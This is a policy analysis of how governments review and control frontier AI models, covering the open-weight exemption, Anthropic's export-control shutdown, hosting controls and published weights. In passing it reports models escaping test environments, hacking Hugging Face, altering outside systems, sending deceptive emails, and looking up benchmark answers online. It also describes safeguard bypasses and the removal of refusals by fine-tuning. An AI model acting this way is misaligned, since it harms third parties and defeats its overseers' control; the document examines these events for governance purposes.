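The June order does not mention open-weight models. The August framework exempts them, according to three people familiar with the policy who spoke to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption covers Chinese as well as American models, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*. Officials told companies that they might include open models later, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

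The White House has not explained the exemption. Tech Brew suggests two reasons. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, so a safety review of it would achieve little. The administration also wants American companies to publish more open models to compete with cheap Chinese ones, and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has said the same about open models in general. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exemption partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association, which were fighting possible restrictions on Chinese open models.

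*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) objects to exempting open-weight models from review, mainly because a model's risks do not depend on the developer's business decision to publish it. Its best example is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because an outside testing company had misconfigured the environment, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the framework as reported, that would exempt version 1.2 from review even though Meta could not recall it, while version 1.1, which Meta can switch off, is eligible for review.

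MacCarthy is less convincing on removable safeguards, replying that people can also strip them from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. That is true, but the developer of a hosted model can refuse a suspicious fine-tuning job or close the account. No one has that control over a person with a copy of the weights. A better reply is that testers should examine an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since some users will run it that way. This would show what the model can do in the worst case while the developer can still decide not to publish it.

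The purpose of the order also counts against the exemption. If the 30 days are meant to let hospitals and banks fix their software before attackers get a powerful hacking tool, they matter at least as much when the tool is about to become permanently available. The administration could answer that open models are still behind the best closed ones, so defenders have already had months with something better. That is reasonable while the gap lasts, but it would justify only an exemption that depends on how capable the model is, and the reported exemption applies regardless of capability.

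The exemption mostly affects American developers such as Meta and the start-up Reflection AI. It has less to do with China than some commentary implies, because Chinese developers would not have volunteered anyway. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios that a voluntary scheme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", two Chinese open-weight models (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

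### How voluntary is the review?

In law, an American developer can ignore the whole procedure. The government's behaviour since June makes this harder to do in practice.

Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" it. The same person said the administration was reacting to the model's "Mythos-like" capability and had not become stricter in general. Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed officials with its hacking skills. The framework did not exist yet, and the order Trump had signed three weeks earlier disclaimed any power of approval.

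Lutnick's department also runs export controls, and in the same month the government issued an order that took two Anthropic models offline. MacCarthy calls the framework "voluntary in name only" because any company that refuses faces this kind of threat. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who, unlike MacCarthy, dislikes regulation, calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

The government added more pledges at the end of September, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson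 (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. It told AI companies to report rogue behaviour and fix it immediately, and warned that late notification and inadequate fixes would "not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls this a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over AI companies. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). It commissioned a report on AI risks and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety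 standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026).

On 3 December the companies and the task force agreed on deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The companies have not agreed on a date for finishing the audits. The accord remains "nonbinding", according to Semafor, as quoted in *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026).

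Review is officially voluntary, but the few companies with the strongest closed models have little real choice. They need government goodwill for many other things, and officials have shown that they will step in when they are worried about a model. A company that publishes its weights, or whose models are well behind the best, faces little of this pressure. Relying on informal pressure also has drawbacks for the government, because a company that disagrees with a request has no written standard to appeal to, and the public can't tell whether officials reviewed a model carefully.

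### Binding duties in Europe and three American states

The European Union has the most extensive binding rules outside China. Under the AI Act, any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market must prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of models that pose systemic risk also have heavier duties, which the Act ties to a compute threshold. The same rules apply to developers based outside the EU, including Chinese and American ones.

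Open-source developers get a partial exemption. If the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the weights and a description of the architecture are public, the developer can skip the documentation for regulators and for businesses. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not cover models that count as a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers who charge for the model or restrict who may use it do not qualify either. Llama 3.1 405B would not qualify, both because it is above the compute threshold and because its licence makes the largest companies ask for permission. Kimi K2.5 is below the threshold, so it avoids the heavier duties unless the Commission designates it as a systemic risk.

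These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to withdraw a model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Many large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice under which they send the Commission a report on a model's risks before releasing it. Meta refused to sign. Even the signatories can release a model without the Commission's consent.

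California, New York and Illinois regulate through disclosure. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. According to The Paypers (November 2026), New York's RAISE Act applies its main duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. That is small for a company of this size, so the law probably works more through embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits. Illinois goes furthest, because SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. But the audit examines the company, which can follow its own safety framework and still release a dangerous model.

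### Three proposals in Congress

The three main proposals in Congress would go further by creating a regulator in the Commerce Department, setting up evaluations, and letting the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer. None would override stronger state laws, and none has passed.

| Proposal | Stage | Does a developer need approval? | What else it would do |
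|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, since revised | No, but the government could block a model | Audits and incident reports; no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed by Senator Adam Schiff | Yes, before releasing an advanced model | Evaluations by a new regulator |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The government could block a model | Government evaluators inside companies; liability; possible limits on the growth of capabilities |

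The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. It grew out of a much longer draft that critics attacked for overriding state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) explains that the July version imposed heavier duties on larger developers. That version also let the government suspend a model's development or deployment. It still overrode new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill. Trahan's revised version drops the override of stronger state laws.

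How much such a law covers will depend on its definitions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the earlier federal draft with the laws of California and New York. The draft counted some safety incidents even if nobody was harmed, which the state laws mostly do not. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, which the state laws include. That omission looks serious after the incidents of summer 2026.

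Three members of the House outlined what appears to be the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). Evaluators working inside a company could notice a problem months before release, but most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time in this field.

The choice between approval and suspension matters most for published weights. If the MONITOR Act treats publishing weights as a release, an American developer would have to keep them private until the regulator agreed. A power to suspend models would keep them private only if the regulator noticed the danger and acted before publication. Liability also works less well after publication. The SAFE AI Act would make developers pay for their models' unintended actions against third parties, but once someone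 else has retrained a published model, a court would have to decide whether it still counts as the original developer's.

Approval also depends on the regulator keeping up. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the strength of a check before release depends on the staff and tools of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body. It also suggests that, because there are only about five frontier developers, the government could test models itself faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could. An understaffed regulator with the power to approve models would have to either delay harmless ones or approve models without examining them.

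In a fourth effort, Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. It would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### What a review before release misses

A model can do damage before anyone releases it. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, at least one of them unreleased, escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents (copies of a model working on tasks by themselves) began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository and sharing partial exploits. A review that begins 30 days before launch, with a nearly finished model, could easily have started after the break-in.

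The August framework does limit employees' access during the review, which Nolan notes is unusual. Before those 30 days, a company can use its model internally however it likes, and the framework provides no process for publicly reporting incidents that unreleased models cause. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state learns only what developers have assessed, but that includes models they never release.

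Testing carries its own risks. When the UK's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity evaluations in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safeguards. More government testing will create more chances for such accidents unless governments isolate the models better.

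Models also change after a review. A developer can improve a hosted model every few weeks, connect it to new tools or let it work longer on each problem. A regulator must decide which of these changes require a new review. Reviewing every change would delay security fixes, but reviewing only models with new names would let developers avoid review by releasing large improvements as minor updates.

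When a model's weights are open, people other than the developer can modify it. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider, with their own duties, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Kimi K2.5, that limit would be about 2 × 10^24 operations, or 1,000 H100s running for roughly two months at 40 percent of peak speed. Removing a model's safeguards can take minutes, so a person who did only that would stay far below the limit and have no duties to the Commission under these rules, even though the modified model may be much more dangerous than the one the developer tested.

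Finally, a review reaches only developers the government can pressure. The EU AI Act covers foreign developers, but a company with no office, staff or income in Europe is difficult to fine. MacCarthy proposes making compliance with American safety rules a condition of selling any model in the United States, whether open or closed, foreign or domestic. That would give a Chinese developer a reason to comply if it earns money from American customers, but not if it gives its weights away and earns its money at home.

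## Can governments control who uses a model that stays on its developer's servers?

A developer that hosts its model still controls it after launch, and a government with authority over the developer can use that control. The United States did so in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models worldwide.

### What a host can do

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was available to the public. Mythos 5 helps with security work that Fable 5 refuses, and Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations that defend important software.

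Smaller AI systems called classifiers check what people ask Fable 5. If one detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic tuned the classifiers to be cautious, and they intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. The company also keeps records of all traffic for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' clouds. It wants the records because an attacker can split a task into many requests that each look harmless.

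A host can withdraw a model without knowing anything about its users, and it can check requests with a classifier without knowing who sent them. To suspend an account, it only has to recognise the account. Serving some people and refusing others because of who they are is much harder, since the host may know little more about an ordinary user than an email address and a payment card.

### The order of 12 June

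On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model, and it treated giving a foreign person access as an export. A foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered an Anthropic engineer on a work visa in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris.

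The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau, BIS, immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities.

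The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents his account alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the bypass, that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort.

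Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It said the flaws the bypass exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. The company argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier models from launching. It still said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a process that Congress has written into law.

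Anthropic later tested the finding on other models, and all of them, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could reproduce the most worrying part of the demonstration. If that is right, the marginal risk (the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible) was close to zero in this case. Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its models back, but the tests are at least specific, unlike the letter.

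There were also reasons to suspect the government's motives. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. But two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which makes it less likely that the order was purely retaliation.

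### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it again, but Fable 5 stayed off. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that senior Anthropic executives, including the co-founder Tom Brown, had been meeting Lutnick and other officials.

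Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether on 30 June. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited a new BIS evaluation of the models' "diversion risks". Fable 5 was back online on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, report serious bypasses quickly, and set aside computing power for government tests. In his letter, Lutnick linked the withdrawal to commitments of this kind, according to DW. The order therefore worked as leverage, since in 18 days officials secured promises they had no power to demand under the voluntary testing scheme, which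 the president had signed ten days before the letter.

Officials had no agreed measure of how serious a bypass must be to justify such an order. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting one. Their proposal scores a bypass on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic says the June bypass would have scored very low on the first criterion. A scale written by the companies it applies to needs outside scrutiny, but even a rough one would have given the two sides specific criteria to discuss.

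### Is access to a model an export?

The June letter rested on two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a BIS regulation that lets the agency require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

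The regulation is a poor fit for the order. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' hacking skills gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but they know of no precedent for using the regulation to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

Both grounds face a more basic difficulty because export law applies only to exports. Under the same BIS opinions that had allowed Chinese companies to rent chips abroad, letting someone use software over a network is not an export as long as no technology or source code is transferred.

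The government could try to rely on the concept of a "deemed export", under which a company that releases controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 user only gets answers to questions, and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to describe this as releasing the model's technology, and cites a 2016 rule in which BIS said that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

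The government's best answer is probably that access gives away some of the technology if a foreign company can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review responds with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. An expert can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code. The analogy is a good argument about what the rules currently say, but it is less reassuring about the danger, because distillation can be much easier than reconstructing source code.

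Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, separates three things the government might be trying to control: model weights, dangerous outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself, but a hosted model's weights never leave the servers. Controlling them would affect only the developer's foreign employees, possibly including those best placed to fix the problem. Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, might also count as technology, because the law's definition covers information needed to develop or use other controlled items. This would justify a duty to filter, but it would justify cutting off all foreign users only if the filters did not work, which the two sides disputed. Controlling access to the running model has the weakest basis in existing law.

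Congress has been considering a bill that would settle much of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would let the Commerce Department regulate a foreign person's use, over a network, of any item under American export jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Wise, a lawyer at Crowell & Moring. An earlier version had stalled in the Senate (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), and the new one went to the Senate Banking Committee.

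The bill's supporters mostly have rented chips in mind, but the House text uses the broad word "item", which could cover a hosted model if the courts accept that a model is an item. The Senate's version is narrower. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* finds the Senate's definition of cloud services too narrow even for rented chips.

The bill counts somewhat against the June order, because the House would hardly have needed to grant BIS a power it already had. But legislatures sometimes pass laws just to remove a doubt. BIS seems to have been cautious afterwards, since its November rule on overseas data centres did not call remote access an export.

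A court might have answered the question. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers and has staff in Canada, sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports that Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the export statutes. Legion also said that each day without the model eroded its ability to survive, according to TechSpot.

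Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, before the court had ruled, and the court doesn't appear to have ruled on the merits since. American courts usually dismiss a case about a withdrawn order unless they think the government is likely to issue it again. So the government hasn't had to defend its reading of the law, and it could still send a similar letter to another developer.

### Why the order could not be aimed

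Anthropic carried out the order within hours, faster than any control on chips or training could work. But the order, which was about foreigners, also cut off every American, because neither the company nor the government had a tool to tell the two groups apart.

A host cannot easily check a user's nationality. An internet address suggests where someone is, and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither identifies foreigners living in the United States, whom the order also covered. To comply without shutting down, Anthropic would have needed a passport or proof of residence from each of the hundreds of millions of people to whom it had deployed the model. Many of them would object to showing a passport to a chatbot company, and the company would then have to protect a database that hackers would want to steal.

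Many requests don't come from someone with an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* lists indirect forms of access, such as a sales platform or coding program that a business has built the model into, or an autonomous agent that sends the prompts. The host can then identify the business but not the employee who typed the question. A nationality check would work only if every business customer also checked its own staff and users, which is how know-your-customer duties spread through banking over many years.

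BIS could have limited the order to the countries named in its own regulation. Such an order would have been easier to obey but would have changed little formally, because Anthropic already did not offer Claude in China or Russia. Its practical effect would have depended on how well the company catches users who disguise their location or buy access through a middleman. The dispute ended with a better-targeted remedy, a classifier that blocks a type of request regardless of who makes it, so users don't have to prove their nationality.

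In July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment, two members of the House proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off dangerous models. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that companies would also have to build the technical means to do so. That requirement may be worthwhile for models running inside a company, which are harder to contain. Companies can already shut off a public service, as Anthropic did on a Friday evening, but Anthropic had no way to turn the model off for some users and leave it on for others.

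A shutdown that affects everyone also harms the country that orders it. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the shutdown led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk. They note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model the next day and advertised it as free of borders. The timing is weaker evidence than they suggest, because Z.ai must have trained the model before the shutdown, but the advertising did exploit a fear that the shutdown had made reasonable. They also say the ban locked most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models, because up to 70 percent of the technical staff are foreign-born. That probably overstates how many were locked out, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, and the order did not apply to them.

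### Staged access for trusted partners

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 and was better at hacking, yet it came back first. One likely reason is that Anthropic already had a list of its users, and the government could approve organisations from it, which it could not do with the public. Anthropic had been giving Mythos models to selected organisations since April through a programme called Project Glasswing. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, were using it by June. The government also had a motive to hurry, because these organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in widely used software.

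Under staged access, a developer starts with a few vetted partners and lets in more as it learns how people use and misuse the model. It can also let different partners use different abilities of the model. Anthropic planned to offer some biologists a version of Fable 5 without the biology safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on. OpenAI also used staged access when it previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and it shared the names of its first partners with the government, which had asked for them.

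This is the most precise control that anyone has used on a hosted model, but it relies on vetting organisations, and an approved company may employ thousands of people. Every partner is another place where an outsider could steal a password or an insider could misuse one. The choice of partners also matters commercially, because a large cloud company is an obvious candidate, while a start-up such as Legion has to wait, perhaps behind a competitor that got in early. The list may also follow national borders, although hospitals and banks abroad run much of the same software. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to American organisations first and was still negotiating over its foreign partners on 30 June.

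### Theft of the weights

All of these controls depend on people having to go through the model's host to use it. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters or logs, and no government order to the developer will affect that copy.

RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for model weights in 2024. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 should stop criminal groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine hacking operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop those states' top-priority operations. RAND expected that reaching level 5 would take years and require help from national security agencies.

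Companies protect model weights mostly with measures familiar from other sensitive work. They reduce the number of people and programs that can read the weights, encrypt the files, require two people to approve a transfer, and test their defences with simulated attacks. The size of the file also helps, because a developer can limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold it. At one megabyte a second, a file as large as Llama 3.1 405B would take more than nine days to copy out, which gives the security team time to notice. The limit need not slow the service much, because answers to users are mostly short text.

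Stronger security slows down research, because scientists who study a model want to examine and change its internals. A developer racing its competitors tends to spend less on security than the public would want, because it bears only part of the harm from a theft. That is a good reason for governments to set a minimum, as the European Union does in general terms for models that pose systemic risk. None of the levels covers a developer that decides to publish its model.

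### Distillation through ordinary accounts

A competitor can also get much of a model's ability without breaking in, by distilling it, which means training another model on its outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which an enthusiastic programmer could easily reach, so a cap on each account's use would not have caught them.

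Price is not much of an obstacle either. Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens at launch, so a million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost about $100,000. The buyer still needs a decent model of its own to train on those answers, and the chips to train it. The resulting model seldom matches the one that produced the answers at everything.

Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across requests and accounts. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request as part of a distillation attempt, Opus 4.8 answers it, so the competitor trains on a weaker model's output. The 30-day records let investigators later connect accounts that had seemed unrelated. Both measures can flag legitimate customers, because a business that tests its own product with thousands of similar questions can look a lot like a distiller. Reliable identity checks would help more here than they would have in June, because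 the host needs to know only which company is behind an account and doesn't need every user's passport. A determined competitor would still try to buy access through companies that pass the check.

Governments have an interest in preventing distillation beyond protecting Anthropic's business. When the company launched Fable 5, it warned that others could release models distilled from it without appropriate safeguards. If a competitor publishes the weights of such a model, people can keep using it even after Anthropic closes the accounts that supplied its training data.

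## What changes once a model's weights are published?

Anthropic could obey the order of June 2026 because every request to Fable 5 went through machines that Anthropic or its partners ran. If it had published the weights on launch day, the order would have come three days too late. Anthropic could have closed its own service and taken down its own copy of the file, but everyone else's copies would have kept working because a downloaded model doesn't need to contact its developer. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that an open-weight model has no "kill switch".

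### What happens to the host's powers

Identity checks are the first control lost. A developer can ask people to register before downloading a model, but registration covers only the first holder of each copy, who can pass the file to anyone.

When people run a model on their own hardware, the developer also has no logs of its use. Solaiman and colleagues point out that outsiders can do little or nothing to monitor such a model. A hacker who uses a hosted model may have to split a job into many innocent-looking requests, as Anthropic feared with Fable 5, while one with a local copy can ask for the whole thing at once. After an attack with a local copy, investigators have no central record to search, only whatever computers they can seize.

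A developer can publish filters, such as Fable 5's classifiers, along with the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on. The developer also cannot suspend a user's account, because running the model doesn't require one.

The developer also loses the power to fix a mistake for every user. When Anthropic trained a better classifier in June, all of Fable 5's users got it at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July 2026, drew scrutiny in August for escaping a closed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot can train this behavior out of later models, but it will remain in any copies of the original K3 that people keep.

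For most users this permanence is an advantage. A researcher can repeat an experiment years later on the same model, and a hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines. Legion LegalTech, the start-up that sued over the loss of Fable 5, would not have lost access to an open-weight model. But the same permanence means the developer can't take the model away from people who misuse it. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, calls the growing hacking capabilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

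A developer can host a model before publishing its weights, but it can't withdraw the weights once they are published. That is a reason to wait, because a few months of hosting would show how people misuse the model while the developer can still respond. Moonshot waits only briefly. It put K3 online on 16 July and promised the weights for 11 days later, and for its successor, K3.1 Pro, the gap was 12 days.

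### How big is the file, and what runs it?

A model with one trillion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 trillion bits, or about 500 gigabytes. Downloading it at 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second takes about 67 minutes. Many offices and some homes have a connection that fast.

Running the model takes more memory than storing it, because the chips also have to hold intermediate results. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that this adds around 20 percent, which brings the total to 600 gigabytes. A standard server with eight Nvidia H100s, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, has 640 gigabytes, so the model just fits, with little room left for long documents.

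Eight H100s cost about $200,000 to buy in early 2025, but renting them is far cheaper for a short job. In mid-October 2026, one H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions, and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At those prices, eight cost about $22 to $28 an hour to rent, or a little over $1,000 for a weekend at the lower rate.

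The same arithmetic applies to models of other sizes. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses a 4-bit format, according to the cloud company Hyperstack.

| Weights, at 4 bits each | File | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Memory needed | Hardware | Rent per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 GB | 32 seconds | about 5 GB | A personal computer | None |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | Under 5 minutes | 42 GB | One H100 | $2.74–3.53 |
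| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 67 minutes | 600 GB | Eight H100s | $22–28 |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | About 3 hours | 1,680 GB | 24 H100s (three servers) | $66–85 |

Running K3 takes fewer servers when the chips have more memory. *Kimi K3 W4AFP8*, a 4-bit version of K3, ran on 16 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B300s could hold K3, and renting the eight chips would cost about $87 an hour at the late-November price in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

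After a model's weights are published, other people can also reduce the hardware needed to run it, without the developer's help. A group called QuantTrio compressed most of K3's weights to 2.5 bits each. The resulting model, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, fits on one server of eight H200s, half as many as the 4-bit version used. This compression can make a model worse at some tasks, but a government that relies on a model's size to keep it out of most people's hands should expect volunteers to start shrinking it soon after release.

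### Who needs a cloud provider?

States, large companies and well-equipped universities can buy the hardware for the strongest open models and run them without anyone's permission. A small company or a criminal gang can usually afford to rent the hardware but not to buy it, so it depends on a cloud provider, which at least has a customer account and a record of payment. A person with only a laptop can run only small models, or pay someone else to run a large one.

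Users can run small open-weight models themselves, without going through an intermediary. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free programs, such as Ollama and LM Studio, that run compressed models on home computers. The Chinese company Alibaba released its Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 with small versions and official instructions for installing them.

These groups don't stay fixed, because each level of ability gets cheaper to run. Gomes cites Stanford University's estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Most of that drop came from smaller models catching up with larger ones, and much less from cheaper chips. Chip rents sometimes rise, as those for the H100 and H200 were doing in late November 2026. So the cost of hardware only delays the spread of a dangerous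 ability, and nobody can predict with much confidence for how long.

### Safeguards that come off

Developers lose every other control once they publish a model's weights, so they have a strong reason to build safeguards into the model itself. They usually do this by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests, but research by the UK's AI Security Institute, which Gomes cites, found that users can remove these safeguards in minutes with a few dozen training examples.

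The refusals are easy to remove because the later training changes little of what the model has already learned. In a 2023 study of fine-tuning, Jain and colleagues compared its effect to a thin wrapper around abilities that remain underneath.

Researchers have tried to make safety training harder to defeat. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model to keep its internal activity unchanged when it reads harmless text, but to shift that activity into an unrelated pattern when it reads harmful text, which disrupts its handling of the subject. Another method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity in ways that provoke the unwanted behaviour and trains the model to behave well anyway.

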